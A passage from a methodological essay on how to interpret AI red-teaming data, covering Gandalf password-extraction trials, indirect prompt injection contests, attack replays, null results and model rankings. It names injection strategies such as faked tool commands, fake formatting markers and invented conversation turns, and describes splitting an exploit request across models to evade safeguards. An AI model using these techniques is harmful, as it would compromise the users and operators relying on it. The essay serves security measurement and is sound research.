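*Close Enough?* extended the test to 663 experiments and used more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. One method matched people who were about equally likely to see the adverts. The other, double machine learning, also used a model to predict who would buy. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which the adverts raised the rate of some action among people who saw them.

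| Action | Experiment | Matching | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 64% | 24% |

Both methods of adjustment came closer to the truth than a raw comparison in roughly four out of five cases, but the remaining errors were often larger than the effect itself. Gordon and colleagues attribute these errors more to the data than to the models. Facebook chooses each advert in an instant auction, and its stored records omit much of the information that determined who saw which advert. Similarly, a challenge log does not record why a player decided to write a script.

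The 2018 paper also gives a reason for caution about E-values. Gordon and colleagues calculated how informative a missing variable would have to be to remove the error in each campaign. For some campaigns, it would have had to explain more than all the measured variables combined. The experiments showed that the error was real, even though a reader might have dismissed such a strong hidden confounder as far-fetched.

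Adjustment has a better record in medicine. In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023), Wang and Schneeweiss used insurance claims to imitate 32 drug trials. They compared people starting one drug with people starting another, matching them on more than 100 characteristics recorded beforehand. They registered each protocol before running the analysis, which made it harder to change the method until it gave the result they wanted.

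Across the trials, the correlation between the database results and the trial results was 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design the researchers could closely imitate with the databases, and 0.53 for the other 16. Two of the trials were still under way when the researchers made their estimates, and the results of both later agreed with the database results.

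Adjustment can bring a database estimate close to a trial's result. In LEADER, a diabetes trial, the hazard ratio for serious heart problems was 0.87. The database estimate was 0.57 before adjustment and 0.82 after matching.

The 0.82 correlation is less reliable than it looks. Wang and Schneeweiss chose trials that seemed possible to emulate, and they decided which emulations counted as close only after the main analysis. Removing one or two unusual trials moved the overall correlation to between 0.44 and 0.86. In a broader review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.58 across 106 pairs of emulations and trials, and 0.83 for the 62 closest emulations.

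Negative controls were only a partial guide to which results to trust. Wang and Schneeweiss checked 35 control outcomes for which they knew roughly what to expect, and 83% came out as expected. But five of the six emulations with a failed control still agreed well with their trials. Three others, on heart failure and lung disease, passed their controls but disagreed with their trials on every measure. In the two lung disease trials, many patients had to stop their existing treatment at the start, which the emulations could not reproduce using the databases, so a control outcome could not have revealed the problem.

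### Whether Crucible resembles the cases that worked

Adjustment worked best where the people being compared had similar reasons for what they did. Most of the trials that Wang and Schneeweiss imitated compared two active drugs, so patients in both groups had an illness that a doctor had decided to treat. Three diabetes trials lacked a good comparison of this kind, so the researchers used a class of older, much cheaper drugs in place of a placebo. They expected patients' wealth to distort the results. All three trials found almost no effect on heart problems, while the adjusted database results showed 10% to 19% fewer heart problems among users of the newer drug.

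The comparison of scripts with typing looks more like those three. Programming ability, like wealth in the insurance claims, probably affects both the choice of method and the result, and the data contain little information about it. Crucible has a clear starting point and a very reliable outcome, and its 6,280 manual pairs provide enough typists to match with script users on most challenges. But it has far fewer than 100 earlier facts about each player, and even 5,000 were not enough in the Facebook case.

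Evidence from medicine may also be a poor guide to a human activity such as hacking. About 93% of the pairs in the 2026 review concerned drugs. Wang and colleagues left out behavioural and educational interventions because these depend heavily on context and are hard to standardise or measure. A script is more like those interventions than like a drug, because its effect depends on who wrote it and what it does.

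Researchers could make an analysis of Crucible more like the successful cases by changing who is eligible. They could include only players who had already run a script on an earlier challenge, then compare those who used a script from the start of their next challenge with those who started it by hand. Everyone in the comparison would be able to program, and eligibility would depend only on information from before the player began that next challenge. Players might still save their scripts for challenges that looked difficult, so the analysis would have to compare results within each challenge. The sample would also be small, because Crucible has only 347 automated pairs in total and each player's first script would count only toward eligibility.

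## Randomised experiments and replays of recorded attacks

Crucible's players chose their own methods, and statistical adjustment can't fully correct for that. An operator can largely avoid the problem by assigning conditions at random, which spreads skilled, persistent and lucky players about evenly across the groups, whether or not anyone has measured those traits. Operators can also replay a recorded attack under conditions they control, so that differences between players don't affect the comparison.

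### The Gandalf trial

Between 1 October and 7 November 2024, Lakera ran a randomised version of Gandalf, from which Pfister and colleagues collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 users. Players still had to extract a password, but they were randomly assigned to a general chatbot, a chatbot that was only supposed to discuss wizards, or a tool that summarised whatever text they entered. The application ran on one of three OpenAI models, also assigned at random.

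The game had six levels. The first had no defence, and the second had only a weak instruction. The next three levels each used a stronger defence: a word filter, a second call to the model to check the exchange, or a long, detailed instruction. Players met these three in random order. The final level combined all the defences.

| Average levels solved | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
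| General chatbot | 1.95 | 1.50 | 1.73 |
| Wizard chatbot | 1.81 | 1.12 | 1.37 |
| Summarising tool | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

With every model, players got furthest against the general chatbot. Players didn't choose their application, so this can't be because stronger players picked the general chatbot. Pfister and colleagues see the result as encouraging evidence that a narrower application is easier to defend. But each application also had its own instructions, example conversations, filter rules and hints, so the trial can't show which part of the narrowing helped.

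Players could also leave the trial for the ordinary game. Even when the trial was the default for every visitor, only about 30% of prompts went to its levels. Players who left solved no further trial levels, so boredom with the summarising tool could partly explain its low averages.

The odds in the draw also changed during the trial. On 23 October, Pfister and colleagues adjusted the weights after checking which combinations were short of data. The chance of getting GPT-4 rose from 10% to 37.5%, and the chance of getting the general chatbot fell from 33% to 18%. Players who joined in early October may have differed from those who joined in November, so it is safest to compare players within each period and then combine the results.

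### What the trial could not settle

The random draw made players comparable at the start of the game, but only those who beat the second level went on to the middle ones. About 62% of players with the general chatbot beat that level, compared with 26% of those with the summarising tool. The players who reached the summarising tool's middle levels were therefore a more select group than those who reached the chatbot's.

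This selection can make a stronger defence look weaker. When GPT-4o-mini ran the summarising tool, 81% of sessions on the second level failed. Only 55% failed on the middle level that added a word filter to the second level's defence. Everyone who reached the filter had already beaten the second level, and many probably still had a trick that worked. Pfister and colleagues note that they can only measure the security each middle level adds for players who had passed the second level.

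The same problem arises among the middle levels, even though their order was random. Players had to beat each level before seeing the next, so those who reached an easy level after a hard one were generally stronger than those who reached a hard level after an easy one. The cleanest comparison would use only the first middle level each player saw.

Pfister and colleagues also warn against using the trial to rank types of defence. They put more work into the long instruction than into the model that checked the exchange, so a difference in results between the two may reflect only that extra work.

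The trial did not assign attack methods, which is its main limitation for comparing them. Each player could type or run a script, as on Crucible. The random draw supports conclusions about the targets, but a comparison of typists with script users would have the same self-selection as before.

### Hacking contests and simulated attackers

Dziemian and colleagues used randomisation in a more limited way in the indirect prompt injection contest. Their random pseudonyms and random default nudged each participant towards one model, but participants could switch models, and nothing nudged them towards a particular method.

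Some hacking contests have controlled what each attacker faced. In *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense*, Hitaj, Denker and colleagues (2025) used contests at security conferences in Bangkok and Turin to test whether misleading log files would draw attackers towards a web page with no weakness. They built two challenges that required the same technique and made each one with and without the misleading logs. One group of players got the misleading logs in the first challenge, and the other group got them in the second. The paper does not state whether players were assigned to groups at random.

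The logs made no significant difference to which page players tried first. In a model of the time players spent on the vulnerable page, the effect of the logs had a z-score of 4.7, while the difference between the two conferences had a z-score of 16. A z-score is an estimate divided by its standard error, and it measures how clearly an effect stands out, not how large it is. Hitaj and colleagues concluded that players at the two conferences differed far more than the researchers had expected.

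Giving misleading logs to everyone in Bangkok and clean ones to everyone in Turin would have made it impossible to separate the effect of the logs from the difference between the crowds. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes a project with this weakness. In mid-2024, 19 skilled attackers worked in a simulated company network that contained psychological traps. The comparison group was a separate set of 20 attackers who began that November and faced no traps. The later group also filled in more detailed hourly surveys, which could have changed how they worked.

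Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, removed differences between players by using a language model as the attacker and changing only its instructions. They started with five real instruction texts from organisations such as Anthropic and Meta. They rewrote each text in nine versions, one for each combination of three kinds of harm and three levels of detail, which made 45 versions in total. They ran 100 attacks per version against each of five target models, and 20,812 of the 22,500 attacks gave usable results.

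| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named in low, medium or high detail | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long text | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With or without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without definitions of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

Only the first row is experimental, because Feffer and colleagues assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail. The other features came with the original texts. Whether a version had examples or definitions depended only on which of the five texts it came from, so those rows compare at most five texts, however many attacks each one produced. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the texts may explain part of these results.

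The first row is also hard to interpret because naming a harm in more detail changes the task. An attacker told to look for physical harm in general can try easier requests than one told to get instructions for making a particular poison. More detail was associated with lower success for physical harm and harm to people's autonomy. For psychological harm, success was highest at the highest level of detail, which accounts for the rise at the end of the row.

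The main patterns held when Feffer and colleagues repeated the work with a more advanced model, first as the target and then as the attacker. But a simulated attacker doesn't get bored, swap tips with friends or decide to write a script because a challenge is hard. Those behaviours make platform logs difficult to interpret, and Feffer and colleagues say that simulations are no substitute for research with human participants. Their results are still a good reason for an operator to show every group the same instructions, unless the experiment is testing the instructions.

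### An experiment for Crucible

Dreadnode could test whether scripts help people solve challenges, but assigning each player to a method would be difficult because many players can't program, and volunteers who dislike their assignment can leave. An encouragement design avoids these problems by randomising only who is offered a script. When new players opened a challenge, a random half would see a ready-made script they could run with one click, and the other half would see the usual page. Players in both groups could still type by hand or use a script.

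Suppose 2,000 people take part, with these invented results:

| | Offered the script | Not offered it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Used a script | 300 (30%) | 50 (5%) | 250 |
| Solved the challenge | 520 (52%) | 480 (48%) | 40 |

The offer led to 40 more solves and 250 more script users. If those 250 people account for all the extra solves, then:

effect of using a script = (52% − 48%) ÷ (30% − 5%) = 4 ÷ 25 = 16 percentage points

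The analysis has to compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not. Comparing the 300 script users with the 700 other players in the offered half would reintroduce self-selection, because those 300 chose to accept.

The calculation assumes that the offer affects success only by getting people to use a script. This assumption could easily fail if the script's code contains ideas for attacks. If 15 of the 700 players who didn't run the script solved the challenge because they had read its code, only 25 of the extra solves would come from using scripts, and the true effect would be 10 points. The script should therefore contain no attack ideas that the ordinary page lacks. The offer might also keep people playing longer, even if they continue to type their attacks by hand. Giving the other half of the players an equally attractive tool that doesn't automate anything, such as a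 notepad, would reduce this risk.

Another assumption is that the offer doesn't discourage anyone from using a script. Some players might enjoy writing their own and lose interest when the site offers them one, though probably not many. The experiment also requires that players don't share the script or its results with people in the other half. Dreadnode could limit this by assigning whole teams, or everyone at the same event, to the same half.

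Finally, Dreadnode would need to know which players used a script. The supplied script could record its own use, but players in both halves might also write their own, and the labels that Mulla and colleagues inferred from the log would not be reliable enough to count those. It would help to ask players at the end whether they had used a script.

The 16 points would apply only to the quarter of players who used a script because they were offered one, not to the 5% who use scripts anyway. Those 5% most closely resemble the script users in Crucible's published data, so a result of 16 points would neither confirm nor contradict the published gap of 22. But a red team deciding whether to hand out a script would probably learn more from the players who respond to an offer.

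The main drawback of this design is that it needs many players. Dividing the 4-point difference by 25% also multiplies its uncertainty by four. With 1,674 players, the number in Crucible's 13-month log, the margin of error would be about 19 points either way, too wide to distinguish a 16-point effect from no effect. With the 15,448 players of the Gandalf trial, it would be about 6 points. An experiment would need about 4,900 players to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A more tempting offer that raised script use by 50 points instead of 25 would reduce this to about 1,200, if the effect of a script stayed the same.

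### Fixed budgets and crossovers

Two other designs would need fewer players, but they answer somewhat different questions.

| Design | What it estimates | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a script to a random half | The effect on players who respond to the offer, including any extra attempts | Needs many players, and the offer must work only through script use |
| Assign a method and cap the attempts | Which method does better with the same number of tries | Leaves out the benefit of cheap attempts |
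| Give each player both methods in random order | The average effect on people willing to use both | Lessons from the first method carry over to the second |

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, compared people with a language model. Each attacker rewrote a personal story to fool a program that classifies statements as truthful or deceptive. The people and the model all had at most ten tries and saw the program's verdict after each one.

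People made a true story look deceptive in 52.2% of cases, and the model did so in 4.2%. People made a lie look true in 52.7% of cases, and the model did so in 90.6%. Across both tasks, the success rates were almost the same, at about 52% for people and 54% for the model. Testing only one task would have shown a clear winner, and reporting only the combined rate would have hidden the differences. A fixed budget makes the number of tries fair, but researchers still have to choose the tasks and report them separately.

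A cap of ten attempts would also remove a script's main advantage, which is that it can send 500. Testing several caps, such as 10, 50 and 500, would show whether scripts produce better attacks or just more of them.

In a crossover design, each player uses both methods, and Hitaj and colleagues' contests show how to arrange one. Suppose there are two challenges and everyone does the easier one first. Group A types on the easy challenge and uses a script on the hard one, while group B does the opposite.

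| | Easy challenge | Hard challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% solved by typing | 40% solved with a script |
| Group B | 66% solved with a script | 24% solved by typing |

Scripts look 10 points worse than typing within group A and 42 points better within group B. The average of −10 and 42 is 16, which is also the advantage of scripts on each challenge. Averaging cancels out the difference in difficulty because, on each challenge, one group types and the other uses scripts. It also cancels out any general improvement between the first challenge and the second.

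A crossover doesn't cancel out what players learn from one method. Someone who finds a promising approach by hand may put it into the script on the next challenge, and the script's results then include an idea found by hand. Players may also quit after the first challenge, more often if it was frustrating. A crossover therefore works better at an event where a few dozen people have agreed to stay for an afternoon than on an open website.

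### Replaying the Arena's successful attacks

Replay lets researchers send the same text to every target. After the indirect prompt injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They sent each attack once to the 13 contest models and to two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that does not reason before answering. Four models that can't process images received only the 2,449 attacks that didn't require images.

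Many attacks failed when replayed, even on the model they had originally broken. At least half of the attacks on the Claude and GPT models, which were among the hardest to break, worked again, and the share was similar for weaker models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. A single recorded success may therefore depend heavily on luck. Dziemian and colleagues say they would ideally have tested each attack several times.

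The replay also changed the ranking of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest in the contest by a wide margin, but in the replay 45% of attacks worked on it, compared with 53% on Qwen3 VL and 51% on Nova 1 Premier. Claude Opus 4.5 remained the strongest, at 2.5%. Each model's rate in the contest depended partly on which scenarios players chose and how well they attacked them, whereas the replay used the same texts against every model that could process images.

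The selection of texts was biased, however. Players had found 344 of them on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 44 on Claude Opus 4.5, because so few attacks had worked on Opus. The replay also tested each model against the attacks found on it, which had an advantage there. About 67 attacks succeeded against Opus. If half of its own 44 worked again, they would account for 22 of those successes, and the success rate for attacks found on other models would be only 1.7%.

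Gemini 3 Pro was not in the contest, so none of the recorded texts came from attacks on it. Only 16% of them worked on it, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 344 texts that had originally worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro can't explain the whole difference. Even if all of them worked again, that model's rate on the remaining texts would still be about 37%. Gemini 3 Pro clearly resists these recorded texts better, but players who could adapt their attacks to it might narrow the gap.

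An attack's success on other models also depended on which model it had originally broken. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Most attacks in the collection had originally broken weak models, so a collection with equal numbers from each model would have produced higher success rates against the strongest models, and perhaps a different order among the rest.

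The ranking of attack strategies also changed. Text that imitates the model's own reasoning ranked first in the contest, but in the replay it succeeded 27% of the time and ranked below at least three other strategies. The top three, which were inserting a ready-made tool command, faking formatting markers, and inventing earlier turns of the conversation, each succeeded around 30% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that imitated reasoning may work less well on other models because models format their reasoning differently. They also urge caution, since most of the replayed attacks came from weak models. As in the contest, the differences are too small, and the strategies overlap too much, to show which one is best.

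### Why failures should be replayed too

Replaying only the successful attacks leaves a selection effect in place, because an attack had to work once to get into the collection. Suppose players send 1,000 texts to one target. Twenty of them work 80% of the time, and the other 980 work 2% of the time.

| | Texts | Expected successes when replayed once |
|---|---|---|
| Worked the first time | about 36 (16 strong, 20 weak) | about 13 |
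| Failed the first time | about 964 (4 strong, 960 weak) | about 22 |

Only 37% of the texts that worked the first time work again, because more than half of them were weak texts that succeeded by chance. The failures include four strong texts that failed by chance. If a researcher replays all 1,000 texts, most of the successes in the second round come from texts that failed in the first. Replaying only the first-round successes would miss these.

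This matters when comparing methods, because a script that sends 500 weak variants collects more lucky successes than a person who types ten messages. The script's recorded successes would therefore tend to do worse on replay. A collection of successes also doesn't show how many times each method failed.

Results also depend heavily on which successful attacks researchers select. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) describes a later Gandalf challenge that randomly assigned each player one of seven models for the whole game. The researchers then sent every successful attack to all seven models, several times each, and scored the results from 0 to 1. The average attack scored 0.18, while the best 210 averaged 0.56. Repetition makes each score more reliable, but a benchmark made from the best attacks does not show how well a typical successful attack works.

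Pfister and colleagues included failed attacks in one of their replays. They took the last prompt from each session on the middle levels, whether or not it had worked, and sent it to all three middle defences. This let them see which attacks each defence blocked. The original trial could not show this because each player had sent an attack to only one defence at a time. The replay sample still leaned towards stronger attacks, because they first removed prompts that the second level's weak instruction had blocked and because a session's last prompt is probably better than the ones before it.

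They later sent recorded prompts to a newer model, GPT-4o. They note that a replayed prompt stays the same whatever the new model answers, whereas players had adapted each message to the previous reply. Success was also harder to judge without a player to guess the password, and many replies that got past the defences did not reveal it.

When a replay combines attacks from people and programs, both also need to have had the opportunity to attack every target. *Render Before Reading* (2026) pooled attacks from human experts and two automated methods and replayed them on six models, counting results over the same 45 combinations of task and goal. The experts had worked on only 42 of the 45, and the other three counted as zero for them. This has little effect on a pooled total, but a score for the experts alone over the same 45 could not exceed 93%.

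Dreadnode could use replay to compare typed and scripted attacks. For each challenge, it would draw a random sample of each type, including failed attempts, and send each attack several times to the same version of the target. If an attack took several messages, it would have to replay the whole conversation. The average success rates would show which method had produced more effective attacks, with the target and the number of tries held equal. They would not show whether scripting had made the attacks more effective, because participants chose their own method.

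## What platform data can establish, and for whom

Comparing attack methods requires random assignment or strong assumptions, but one success is enough to show that an attack is possible. A player who gets an email agent to forward a confidential file has shown that attackers can make it do so, whether that player was an expert, ran a script or had already failed a thousand times.

### One success is enough

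Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof". It produces an example rather than a measurement, so their conditions for comparing success rates do not apply to it, and self-selection does not weaken it.

Both of Gray Swan's large contests produced proofs of this kind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts in the 2025 challenge, succeeded more than 62,000 times and broke all 22 models. In the later contest, on indirect prompt injection, 464 people broke all 13 models. Writing for Gray Swan about that contest in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) concluded that "no model came out clean", and the data fully support this.

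The proof holds only if the success is real. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the later contest, succeeded about 60 times in 12,000 attempts. A judge that mistakenly counted one in every 200 failed attempts as a success would report about 60 successes even if nobody had broken the model. That is very unlikely to have happened here, because in most scenarios a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and at least half of the recorded attacks on the Claude models worked again when replayed.

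Claims from outside a contest need the same check. Eduard Kovacs of the trade publication SecurityWeek reports that a researcher claimed to have broken Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. Anthropic was judging its own product, so an independent check would have been more convincing.

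A single success also does not show how often the attack works. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a 2024 event at the hacking conference DEF CON where organisers required participants to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs. This is a higher standard than a single bad output, and more useful to a developer deciding what to fix first.

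How much harm an attack allows is also a separate question. Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. The ratings depend on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily others could find it. One of the examples is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw before any other tool could, that jailbreak would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would get the lowest rating, because every scanner detects the flaw.

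### When nobody gets in

Failed attacks are much harder to interpret than successful ones. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an AI assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and trick it into leaking secrets. About 2,000 people made about 6,000 attempts, and nobody succeeded.

Statisticians have a quick way to interpret a run of failures, called the rule of three. It sets (1 − p)^n, the chance that n independent tries all fail, to 5% and solves for p:

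highest plausible success rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

With 6,000 failures, the limit is 3 ÷ 6,000, or 0.05%. If the true rate were any higher, a run of 6,000 failures would have been less than 5% likely.

The answer depends on what counts as a try. The table shows the rule applied to Irarrázaval's challenge and to a test of Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent. Anthropic reported the test in July 2026 in the model's system card, the safety report released with the model. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with ten attempts each.

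| Test | What counts as one try | Failures | Limit on the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | one attempt | 6,000 | 0.05% |
| Email assistant | one person | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| Browser agent | one attempt | 1,290 | 0.23% |
| Browser agent | one scenario | 129 | 2.3% |

The larger limits are safer to use, because attempts by one person, or in one scenario, tend to succeed or fail together.

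A system with a very low limit can still have a serious weakness. If the rate for the email assistant were exactly 0.05%, an attacker who sent 10,000 varied emails would have a 99% chance of at least one success. The limit also covers only attackers like those who took part, who made an average of three attempts each, which is few for any serious contest. Willison also warns that 6,000 failures don't guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach would fail.

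SC Media reports that a public bug bounty for Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work. Participants found two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks but no universal one. After the model's release, the US government suspended its export for two weeks over a jailbreak, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. That jailbreak may not have been universal, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the bounty's result. But it shows that 100,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak didn't prove the model safe.

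Null results are more informative when testers state their skill and effort. In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the testing company Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get the model to reproduce known software exploits. The testers got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they did get one by splitting the task into harmless-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the dangerous parts. From this account, a reader can tell roughly what kind of attacker failed and how hard they tried, which is the same kind of information that ecologists' occupancy models depend on.

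### Ranking the models

A stronger claim is that a platform can show which models are safer. In the indirect prompt injection contest, attackers succeeded in 0.5% of chats with Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 8.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest rate among the 13 models.

Dziemian and colleagues argue that these differences reflect the models rather than the attackers. They point to the hidden model names, the similar number of attackers per model (130 to 160 for most), and the ranking of the models, which stayed largely the same throughout the contest. But they warn that effort was uneven and that the rates do not measure security in real deployments.

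Comparing models this way is safer than comparing methods. The log records which model received each attempt, whereas Mulla and colleagues had to infer who was using a script. Many players also attacked several models, so the models' rates partly reflect the same players' skill and persistence. Hiding the models' names made it hard for strong players to seek out a particular one, but nothing can stop script use from depending on who can program.

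The protection is only partial, because most participants skipped any given model. The stable order makes a fluke in one week unlikely, but the order would also be stable, and still wrong, if strong players favoured certain models throughout.

Even when model names are hidden, a player who notices that one model is easy to break may stay with it and send variants of whatever worked, which raises that model's attack success rate. For illustration, suppose that 80% of the roughly 1,670 successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro were such variants. Removing them would leave about 330 successes in 18,300 attempts, or 1.8%. That would still be more than three times the rate for Opus 4.5, even with every success against Opus counted.

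Chance can't explain that gap, but it could explain smaller gaps. If clustering by player multiplied the margins of error by 5.5, as in the earlier design effect example, the interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro would run from about 6.4% to 10.6%. The interval for Opus 4.5 would run from near zero to about 1.2%, which includes Sonnet 4.5's rate.

The size of the gap also depends on the definition of success. When harmful actions alone count, about 16% of attempts succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and roughly 2% against Opus 4.5, making Gemini about eight times as vulnerable. When success also requires concealment, Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable, because about half of its harmful actions passed the concealment check, compared with 24% of those by Opus.

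The models ran under different settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned before answering, while the organisers switched reasoning off for the others. They also asked some companies to turn off the filters that normally protect their models, so players attacked something different from the full product that customers buy.

Anthropic proposed the competition and made suggestions on its design, and its model came first. Players couldn't identify the models, so they were unlikely to favour one company, but the choice of scenarios and success criteria can still affect a ranking. OpenAI, Meta and two government institutes also advised the organisers, which makes deliberate bias less likely.

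The best support for the ranking comes from outside the contest. Claude models were also the most robust in the 2025 challenge, which had different scenarios and included direct attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on every model, Opus 4.5 stayed first, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer last. The platform data are therefore good evidence that Opus 4.5 was harder to break than Gemini 2.5 Pro in tasks like these, but poor evidence for the order of models with similar rates or for any exact ratio between two models.

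### A stronger attacker can change the order

Rankings can also change with the attacker. In the September card, Anthropic reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learned partly from techniques used in Gray Swan's contests. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios. The last column adds probes, which inspect what an agent reads and flag likely injections.

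| Model, with reasoning on | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |

Opus 5 was the second most robust of the four against the earlier attacker and the least robust against the stronger one. Adding probes changed the order again and put Fable 5.1 first.

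The table ranks whole systems because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers when a filter flags a request as a possible cyber risk. Against the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests to Fable 5.1 that got a valid response, and 57% of those to Opus 5. These handovers may explain part of the change in ranking, but they can't explain all of Opus 5's failures, since the stronger attacker also succeeded when Opus 5 itself answered.

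The same card reports that Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 of the stronger attacker's requests directly, and none of those attacks succeeded. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the attack success rate at about 0.1%, but only for the kind of requests that the filter let through. Those requests may have been easier to resist than the ones the filter sent to the older model.

### Players and real attackers

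The fifth premise is that results from players also hold for real attackers. Dziemian and colleagues describe their attack success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injected text, because players could read the preceding conversation and knew which action to trigger. Someone planting text on a web page would have to guess what the user had asked for and which tools the agent had.

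In the July card, Anthropic makes a similar argument about its automated tests. It says that real attackers typically don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts increase their risk of detection. It presents this as a general expectation and gives no figures on real attacks to support it.

The contest's rates are an upper bound only with respect to information. Each rate averages in beginners' first tries and experiments that nobody expected to work, whereas a skilled attacker would send only the best texts. Gray Swan's benchmark of very strong attacks gives some idea of the difference. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5, about nine times the model's rate in the contest. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.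 The benchmark and the contest may have used different scenarios, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

The players also attacked in a single turn, so the rates don't cover attackers who build up to a harmful request over several exchanges. But the filters were disabled, so the rates may overstate how often real attackers would succeed, since they may have to get past filters as well.

Players, criminals and ordinary users differ in ways that affect which results carry over:

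| | Contest players | Criminals | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Prizes, rank, curiosity | Money, data or sabotage | Getting a task done |
| Access | Full conversation and a stated goal | Usually partial knowledge of the target, but free use of many public models for practice | Their own account and files |
| Time and tools | A few weeks, usually alone | Months if it pays, with hired help and automation | Very little |
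| Cost of a failed try | Almost none | Possible detection or loss of an account | A wasted minute |

Criminals can practise in private, which weakens detection as a deterrent. They can rent the same model, build a rough copy of the target's setup, and fail thousands of times without the victim noticing. Then they only need to send the text that worked. Anthropic points out in the September card that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it.

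The average success rate matters little to an attacker who practises first. If five texts out of 1,000 always work and the rest always fail, the average is 0.5%, but sending one of those five to a thousand people could compromise them all. If every text works 0.5% of the time, sending any one of them to a thousand people would compromise about five. A contest's success rate can't distinguish between these cases, although replaying each text several times could.

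Prizes can also draw players towards different weaknesses from those that interest criminals. A contest pays the same for a harmful action whether or not anyone could profit from it, while a criminal may ignore many easy exploits and spend months on one that gives access to a bank account. The share of attacks on a platform that use a particular strategy is therefore a poor predictor of whether criminals will use it.

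The logs are even less informative about ordinary users. With indirect injection, users are the victims, and their risk depends mostly on how often they encounter a planted attack. No contest measures that, since every attempt in the log is an attack. With an attack that works 8.5% of the time, an agent would be compromised about once in 12 million emails if one email in a million contained the attack, and about once in 12,000 if one in a thousand did.

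There is little evidence from real use in 2026. Kovacs reports that, after the claimed break of Fable 5, Anthropic reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. Such a review is more relevant to real attackers than any contest, but it can find only the attacks that the company's monitoring detects.

Platform data is better evidence that real attackers could break a system than of how often they would succeed. If a player broke a system, a criminal with the same access to the same version could break it too. A criminal with less information might fail, and one with more time might find a more serious vulnerability.

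### How laboratories and governments use the results

Laboratories mostly use contests to collect attacks for later tests. For its July card, Anthropic used a benchmark of 1,130 attacks from a new Gray Swan competition with 28 scenarios, built with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and other developers. It replaced a benchmark from the 2025 challenge, on which Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

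In the July card, the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Anthropic describes Sol as ten times as likely to be successfully attacked. With a single attempt, the rates were 0.2% and 3.1%, a ratio of about 15. Each ratio holds only for the number of attempts it was measured at and for one set of recorded attacks.

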